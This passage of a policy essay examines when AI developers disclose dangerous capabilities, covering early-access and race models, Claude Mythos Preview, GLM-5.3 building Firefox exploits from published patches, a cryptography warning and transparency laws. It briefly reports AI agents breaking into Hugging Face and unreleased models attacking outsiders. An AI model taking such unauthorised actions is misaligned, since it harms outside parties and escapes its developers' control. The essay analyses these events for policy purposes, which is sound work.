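Here b is the benefit from using the model at each moment, and H is the harm, which includes opportunistic misuse and grows faster the further adversaries pull ahead of defenders. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years, and I is a one-off penalty for losses such as being unable to recall the weights.

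A period of early access for selected defenders gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the probability of this is:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The table applies this formula to two cases. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection and adversaries take about 13 months to find a substitute. In the less favourable case, defenders take two years and adversaries three months.

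| Length of early access | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

Giving defenders a longer period of early access soon stops helping, because success then depends on how fast they work compared with adversaries. If adversaries took six months on average to find a substitute, roughly the current lag of open-weight models, even unlimited early access would succeed only 56% of the time.

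With the baseline numbers, the best policy was to give defenders early access for 1.72 years, which had a welfare score of −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards was close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted release at −1.955. Commey warned against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the model allowed at most two years of early access and the best answer was close to that limit.

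Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of numbers. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of numbers he used and are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations drawn from a narrow range and 32.3% of those drawn from a wide one.

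Commey chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, since nobody has measured most of them. The assumption that defenders and adversaries find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If both are waiting for the same rival to publish its weights, they will get their substitute on the same day. Withholding then delays them equally, unless adversaries have another route, such as theft.

The baseline probably favors controlled access too much in one respect, because it assumes that controlled access causes no one-off losses. These losses are unlikely to be zero, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone releasing the AI model. However, the result also depends on I, the irreversible loss from open release, which whoever runs the calculation has to supply. Someone who thinks a release could contribute to a catastrophe will choose a large value for I and get a different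 result.

The greatest limitation for early warning is that none of the four policies is simply to tell people about a capability. A company can combine disclosure with any of the four, and defenders can take some useful steps without the model, such as installing overdue security updates. Disclosure may also help defenders deploy protection faster, which would raise μ.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

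Anthropic tried something close to early access for defenders when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company announced both the model and the partners' programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Everyone therefore received the warning at the same time, but only the partners could use the model.

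Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and they expect other models to catch up. They report that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because it was concerned about misuse, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

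If GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview's important abilities, defenders had nearly five months of warning. They may have had longer, because GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from August, those models had reached its level before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, a model can build a working exploit without matching Mythos Preview on every test.

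In June, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate moot. He was a little early, since GLM-5.2 had at that point matched Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. Even so, his argument shows how short-lived the benefit of withholding can be.

The number of vulnerabilities found is an incomplete measure of success, because someone still has to write a fix for each one and users have to install it. Without figures for those steps, nobody can say how much the head start improved protection. Defenders outside the programme may have gained less, because they knew of the danger but had no access to the model that could find flaws in their software.

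Z.ai objected to this inequality. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. The complaint is reasonable, but open weights give the same tools to small criminal groups. Anthropic could have met part of the objection by admitting more defenders to its programme. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners little time to protect anything. With the baseline numbers in Commey's model, a delay that short works only about 9% of the time.

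### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Computer security researchers have long faced a similar problem when they find flaws in other people's software. Many use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has a fix ready. A deadline discourages the maker from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, popularized a 90-day limit.

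A longer deadline gives the maker more time to write a good fix, but it also gives criminals more time to discover the same flaw while users know nothing about it. Arora, Telang and Xu worked out in 2008 how to choose the best delay for society as a whole. Commey's early-access period involves the same trade-off, except that the risk is adversaries finding a substitute model rather than rediscovering the flaw.

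AI makes the end of this process more dangerous. A published fix shows attackers which part of the program was faulty, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work.

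The researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model created working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough for each attack to read files from a user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. After setup, an attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research in total.

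The same approach failed against Google Chrome, at a similar overall cost. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers practised coordinated disclosure themselves, reporting this flaw to Mozilla and publishing their findings two days after the fix reached users on 27 October. They recommended that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and shorten the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but even a week may be too long if an attack takes 12 hours to build.

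GLM-5.3 never refused to help during these experiments, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked them. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could describe it the same way. This supports Anthropic's finding that the model's safeguards are weak.

A flaw in Firefox is a fairly easy case for coordinated disclosure. Mozilla can fix it, and most people will receive the new version automatically. Often no single organisation can fix a dangerous AI capability, because it threatens thousands of companies and public services at once. Telling all of them in confidence would be nearly the same as telling the public.

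### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The most serious recent disclosure concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private and proves who sent a message. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, originally chosen to resist attacks by quantum computers.

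The companies told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and would move critical systems before then.

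A fix already existed in this case, but installing it throughout the internet will take much longer than updating a browser. Publishing full details after a 90-day deadline would be reckless if most systems were still vulnerable. The companies could give a useful warning without details because the advice to switch to the new standards is much the same whichever algorithm is weak. An attacker learns from the statement that a weakness exists and that AI can find it, but not where to look.

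When a warning leaves out the details, an organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Bitcoin relies on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say in their statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves.

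Officials had added to the confusion three days earlier by issuing two notices on the same day. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a serious weakness may not yet be easy to exploit, but readers had too little detail to judge. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

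Outsiders can't calculate how much warning time the public lost while the companies talked to the government, because the statement places the discoveries only "in recent months". No one can know how long the secret will last, either. The statement doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a third laboratory might soon find them too. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

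Anyone who informs a government first also assumes that it will act as a defender. The NSA protects American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones, so it could exploit weaknesses in other countries' encryption. In this case it urged people to switch, but a different government, or the same one on another occasion, might keep quiet.

### When no fix exists

Some warnings come too late for any fix. If the weaknesses let someone decrypt messages, then anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic could read it later, even if the senders have since switched to the new standards. A warning would still help the senders, because they could change any passwords those messages contained and stop sending secrets by the vulnerable method.

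A model that could help design a biological weapon would be a harder problem. Defenders might need years to develop vaccines or improve screening of people who order dangerous materials, so it would make no sense for the finder to publish everything after a set deadline. The developer could disclose that the model has the capability, give governments and a few specialists enough detail to check the claim, and keep the method and the weights secret for as long as necessary.

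OpenAI gave a public warning of this general kind when it announced Astra's hacking ability before releasing the model. Such an announcement helps attackers less than a demonstration would. But most defenders then have to decide how much to spend on protection without seeing the evidence, and they may hesitate if the warning comes from a company that profits when people think its model is powerful.

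## Competition and trade secrets

A warning about a dangerous model reaches the developer's competitors as well as attackers and defenders. Competitors may work faster once they know what is possible, and if they also get the science and code, they can catch up. The leading developer may then have too little time to fix the problem it warned about.

### Bostrom's argument about pausing

Bostrom worried mainly that sharing science and code would narrow the gaps between the leading developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data, so more developers end up near the front. He expected this to matter most just before superintelligence, when the leader might need to stop improving its system and work on controlling it. Some of that work may be impossible to do in advance because it depends on the details of the finished system.

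Bostrom imagined a safety method that takes six months of extra work once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still be three months ahead. But if it publishes code that saves its nearest rival six months, its lead shrinks to three months, and doing the safety work would put it three months behind.

Current leads may already be too short. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, and the gaps between the leading closed-model companies are probably smaller.

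A developer with a lead can also accept a safety method that makes its system perform worse. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slow version for a while, but one in a close race might lose the race by doing so. He added that a larger group of competitors is more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards, and is less likely to agree on restraint.

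A lead makes a pause possible, but the leader still has to choose to pause. This argument is also mainly against sharing science and code, though disclosing capabilities could make a race worse too. Bostrom had earlier helped write a mathematical model of how this could happen.

### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

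Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. Suppose one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. But if it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when:

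s = µ / (en)

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions:

s = x / (en − e + 1)

If every team knows every capability, only the gap ∆ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must lower its own safety below s − ∆. It gains nothing from this if s − ∆ is no more than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore take precautions up to:

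s = ∆ / e

In all three cases, s can't exceed 1.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the three formulas give safety levels of 1, x/2 and ∆. The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of capabilities, and then the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
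| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A leader that knows its rivals are close abandons most of its precautions, while one that knows it is far ahead has less need to rush. In this example, the added risk from close races outweighs the reduced risk from the others, so public information about the teams' positions raises the average risk.

The body of the paper describes exceptions to this, although the abstract makes it sound like a general rule. When e and µ are both 0.5, public information is safer than private information. The average risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if every team knows every team's capability.

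The model also suggests that sharing code is worse than sharing information about capabilities. Shared code narrows the differences between teams, which a smaller µ can represent. Starting from the two-team example, making capabilities public raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. Halving µ as well raises it to 67%, as does keeping µ at 2 but adding three more teams. These figures support Bostrom's decision to judge the two kinds of openness separately, though they aren't forecasts.

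### What changes when luck matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. They consider two states racing to build a powerful military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference between its score and its rival's:

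1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference))

The parameter m represents the decisiveness of the race. If a state is ahead by 0.3, its chance of winning is 57% when m is 1 and 86% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100% and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

With high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. A lower m means luck decides more of the race, so a state gains less by cutting precautions. Two closely matched rivals who know each other's capabilities therefore become much more careful as m falls. Under private information, weak competitors keep taking risks because they don't know how far behind they are. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions mainly because one assumes that the best score always wins.

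Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They illustrate the danger of openness with the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which publicly revealed a close race and made the United States hurry. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

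The researchers expect m to rise as a technology nears completion and luck matters less. If so, openness about capabilities is safer early in development, and secrecy is safer near the end. This complicates the early-warning argument, because the public most needs warnings about the strongest systems.

They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser can cause a disaster too. This fits the events of 2026, when unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked outsiders without their developers having to win a race first.

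The models in both papers leave out the people whom early warning is supposed to help, including regulators who could stop an unsafe project and outside researchers or defenders. The competitors also cannot make agreements, which may depend on knowing what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

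Real people may also respond differently from the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to take more risks. This casts some doubt on the hope that competitors will race less if they learn they are behind.

### Whether rivals race regardless

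Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would lead to a race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety. In his AI Futures Project essay against secret development, he says he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects China's government to learn what American companies have built through spying and hacking, so secrecy wouldn't slow the main foreign rival. He thinks a serious slowdown requires an international agreement.

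Kokotajlo proposes something between secrecy and open weights. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the models without terrorists being able to download them. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate this drawback.

His argument about spying is weaker for American companies competing with one another, because they probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published test scores and employees' comments could show a domestic rival which research direction works, and help it persuade investors to fund the same research. Information might also flow from careful companies to reckless ones if the careful companies disclose more.

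Some evidence suggests that news changes what rivals do. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So OpenAI had not already been working on it as hard as it could. But rumours were enough to prompt the effort, which suggests that secrecy doesn't protect a lead very well either.

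A company in a closer race also won't necessarily spend less on safety. If it would have used little of a long lead for safety, shortening the lead does the public little harm. Kokotajlo's case for disclosure is therefore stronger if companies wouldn't use their leads to pause.

### Whether a safety warning gives away progress

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments publish their methods for aligning AI, or making it behave as intended, but keep secret the methods that make it more capable. It argues that a country gains little from monopolising a technique for detecting deception, because the technique doesn't help anyone train a larger model, and that everyone is safer if a rival adopts it too.

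Bostrom's analysis gives another reason to share safety methods without opening all AI research. He expected safety research to be fairly open already, so he thought opening everything would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

But some alignment methods also improve capability. The proposal concedes that this is true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It suggests publishing such methods without the details that help capability, even if others then can't fully reproduce the work, and accepting a small competitive disadvantage when those details can't be left out. Its claim that sharing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically" is therefore too strong. A method that makes a model more trustworthy also lets its owner sell it for more demanding work.

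The two kinds of information are easier to separate in some disclosures than in others. A company can report that its agents used an unauthorised channel without revealing how it trained them. Results from a test for dangerous capabilities are harder to separate, because reporting the danger means reporting a capability. Explaining the cause of a fault often requires some information about training. For example, to explain why ChatGPT flattered users and kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI had to describe the rewards that caused this behaviour. Its descriptions were too general for a rival to copy the whole training process.

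Kokotajlo thinks the arguments in a safety case wouldn't help rivals much. This is plausible if the case describes how a company limits and monitors its agents. If the case depends on how the model was trained, the company may have to disclose more.

Even a warning with no technical details can reveal progress. In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. Its rival then decides whether to speed up. More advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead. In the worked example, a warning raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory has reached an important milestone from 22% to 60%.

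The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they report dangers less often. Ding compares two sizes of reward for reporting, then adds a way to inform defenders confidentially. The reporting rates in the table apply to laboratories that have found a danger.

| | Moderate reward, public warnings only | Larger reward, public warnings only | Moderate reward, confidential reports also possible |
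|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward produces more warnings but also more racing, and in this example the racing does more harm than the extra warnings prevent. Confidential reporting works much better. Ding also shows that if a laboratory warns only to reduce its own accident risk, its warnings make an accident less likely overall, even though some speed up the rival.

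The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that confidential reports never leak and that defenders act on them. OpenAI's leaders failed to act on their own team's observations before the Hugging Face attack, so a confidential report is not enough if its recipients can ignore it. Ding's result still supports coordinated disclosure for specific software flaws.

Companies often disclose much more than the bare warning in Ding's model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, included benchmark results along with the warning about hacking. According to Ding, Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

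### What developers lose by disclosure

Training methods are probably the most valuable secrets. A company that spends heavily on research hopes to profit from the results before others copy them. Bostrom connects this to an argument in economics, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, that some monopoly power encourages innovation. A rule that forced companies to share everything might therefore lead them to do less research, which people who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome.

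Companies would still have some reasons to do research. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor gets a head start. Original research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire the best ones, as Sutskever recognised in his email to Musk.

Rivals can also copy a model without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, they train their own model on a stronger model's answers. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. The threat gives companies a reason to hide their models' written reasoning, even though safety researchers can learn a lot from it.

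Disclosure can also reveal product plans. If a company reports that a model in training has reached a certain ability, rivals can guess what it will sell next and prepare a competing product. Waiting until launch to report the ability would protect the plan but remove most of the warning time. A confidential report to a regulator during training would protect the plan better than a public one if the regulator kept it secret, but the warning would be useful only if the regulator could act on it.

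The effect of disclosure on investors is less clear. They may lose confidence if a company announces that its safeguards failed or that it has paused training, since either could delay new products. But news of a powerful and dangerous capability may impress them. Companies therefore have more reason to publicise what their models can do than to admit failures to control them, although the public needs both kinds of information.

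A disclosure rule that applied to every developer would reduce some of these losses. A company that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, but under a common rule it would also learn from their disclosures. Investors would be less likely to punish a company for admitting a fault if its competitors had to admit theirs.

### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could escape a dangerous race by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing to take more precautions. Competing companies have to be careful about all of these because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm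 to competition against the benefits. Telling a rival about a security flaw is fairly easy to defend under that rule, but agreeing with a rival to delay new products is much riskier.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage them even when they are clearly beneficial. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidance on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe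 harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Legal uncertainty affects even cooperation that serves the companies' own interests. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation, they were unsure how much the law let them share.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and asked for an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Europe had no authority that the companies could ask for such a waiver. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

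Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They claimed the agreement harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Such statements don't prove an agreement, because executives can reach the same view separately, but the case gives company lawyers another reason to discourage cooperation.

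Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Critics suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could also preserve their lead, but that doesn't show that their safety concerns are insincere.

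In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common view was that companies don't need an exemption from antitrust law but would benefit from guidance. Several experts favoured business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. Another preferred government regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. At least one was willing to consider an exemption.

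One expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's decision in the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case. The society had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected this defence. A court could likewise reject a safety defence of an agreement between AI companies to slow down.

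The experts were considering a harder case than the exchange of safety information. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A company can publish a fault without making an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law should restrict such disclosures much less. A description of a failed safeguard would be poor evidence of a conspiracy, but a promise to slow down if rivals do the same could end up in a complaint like the one filed in September.

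## Published reports and the laws that require them

Companies would lose less by disclosing faults if their rivals had to do the same. Until 2025 no American law required AI developers to disclose faults, and they decided what to publish about safety and when. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made some safety reports compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

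### What developers publish

Developers write a safety framework in advance, listing the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. A framework document that METR (2025) put in the public domain also covers security, monitoring after release, and estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Such estimates could alert outsiders to abilities that no model has yet.

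A framework can commit a company to less than it seems to. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by strength, from those that allow or encourage a practice to those that request or demand it. They found requests for safety evaluations but no demands. OpenAI prioritized biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which left out 21 of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks from MIT. An internal group advised on safeguards, but the chief executive could overrule it, and he also co-led the board committee that oversaw his decisions. The test is harsh, because the researchers found no demands partly on the grounds that the framework is only a PDF, which is true of any voluntary policy.

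A system card reports what the developer found when it tested a particular model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes tests of the model's safeguards, its hacking ability, its behaviour when working on its own, and its alignment in unusual and extreme situations.

Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, which assess the danger from its models and practices more generally. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was sceptical of the reports at first but had changed his mind. The August 2026 report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. He was moderately reassured, on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

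Readers can't check that assumption, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies. He wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and concludes that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is.

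Companies can reasonably leave some information out of their published reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But readers can't tell whether a company omitted something to protect the public or to protect its own interests.

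### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they have disclosed particular information. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, collected the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond to their scores.

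The average score on the index was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

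The fall from 58 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025, making several harder to satisfy. They still found that some companies had become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies scored in every edition, those two went from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

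Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most reported safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

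Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download did not guarantee a high score. Among companies that do so, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

A high score is also weak evidence that a company gives early warning of problems. The index gives water use and data workers' pay the same weight as tests for dangerous abilities, which makes sense for a general measure of transparency. It scores companies on their flagship models, and a company satisfies the indicator on risk evaluation by publishing results when it releases the model. A company could therefore get full marks on that indicator while telling nobody about a dangerous model it had used internally for six months.

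### Late and missing reports

Companies don't always publish safety reports when they release a model. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that both companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it wasn't a frontier model. Some people argue that Google didn't break its promise, because the wording didn't require a report on the day of release.

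Neither omission is known to have hidden a serious danger. But the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks while outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested it for dangerous abilities at all. Even a thorough report can't warn people of a model's dangers before its release if it is published afterward.

### The four measures Kokotajlo and Ball proposed

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed four transparency measures in TIME magazine. They had disagreed over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year, so their joint proposal suggested that transparency might appeal to both sides. Transformer quotes their view that transparency "is the key to making AI go well", and that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts don't know what companies are building.

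| Proposed measure | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability | Not law |
| Publish the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow | Not law, though some companies do it voluntarily |
| Publish safety cases and assessments of possible risks | Partly law: California requires published frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but not full safety cases |
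| Protect employees who report dangers | Law in California, for some employees and some dangers |

Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. This measure would give the earliest public warning, but it has made the least progress. California's law includes a weaker version for officials only. The EU comes closest on the second measure, because companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to explain to regulators how they intend a model to behave.

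### What California, New York and the EU require

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that after lobbying by the technology industry, the bill became weaker and lost some safety and liability provisions.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Her amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the same core duties in both laws, which require developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) argue in *With the RAISE Act, New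 York Aligns With California* that this convergence matters more than the remaining differences.

The EU's AI Act is broader and states its requirements in general terms. Developers can follow a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
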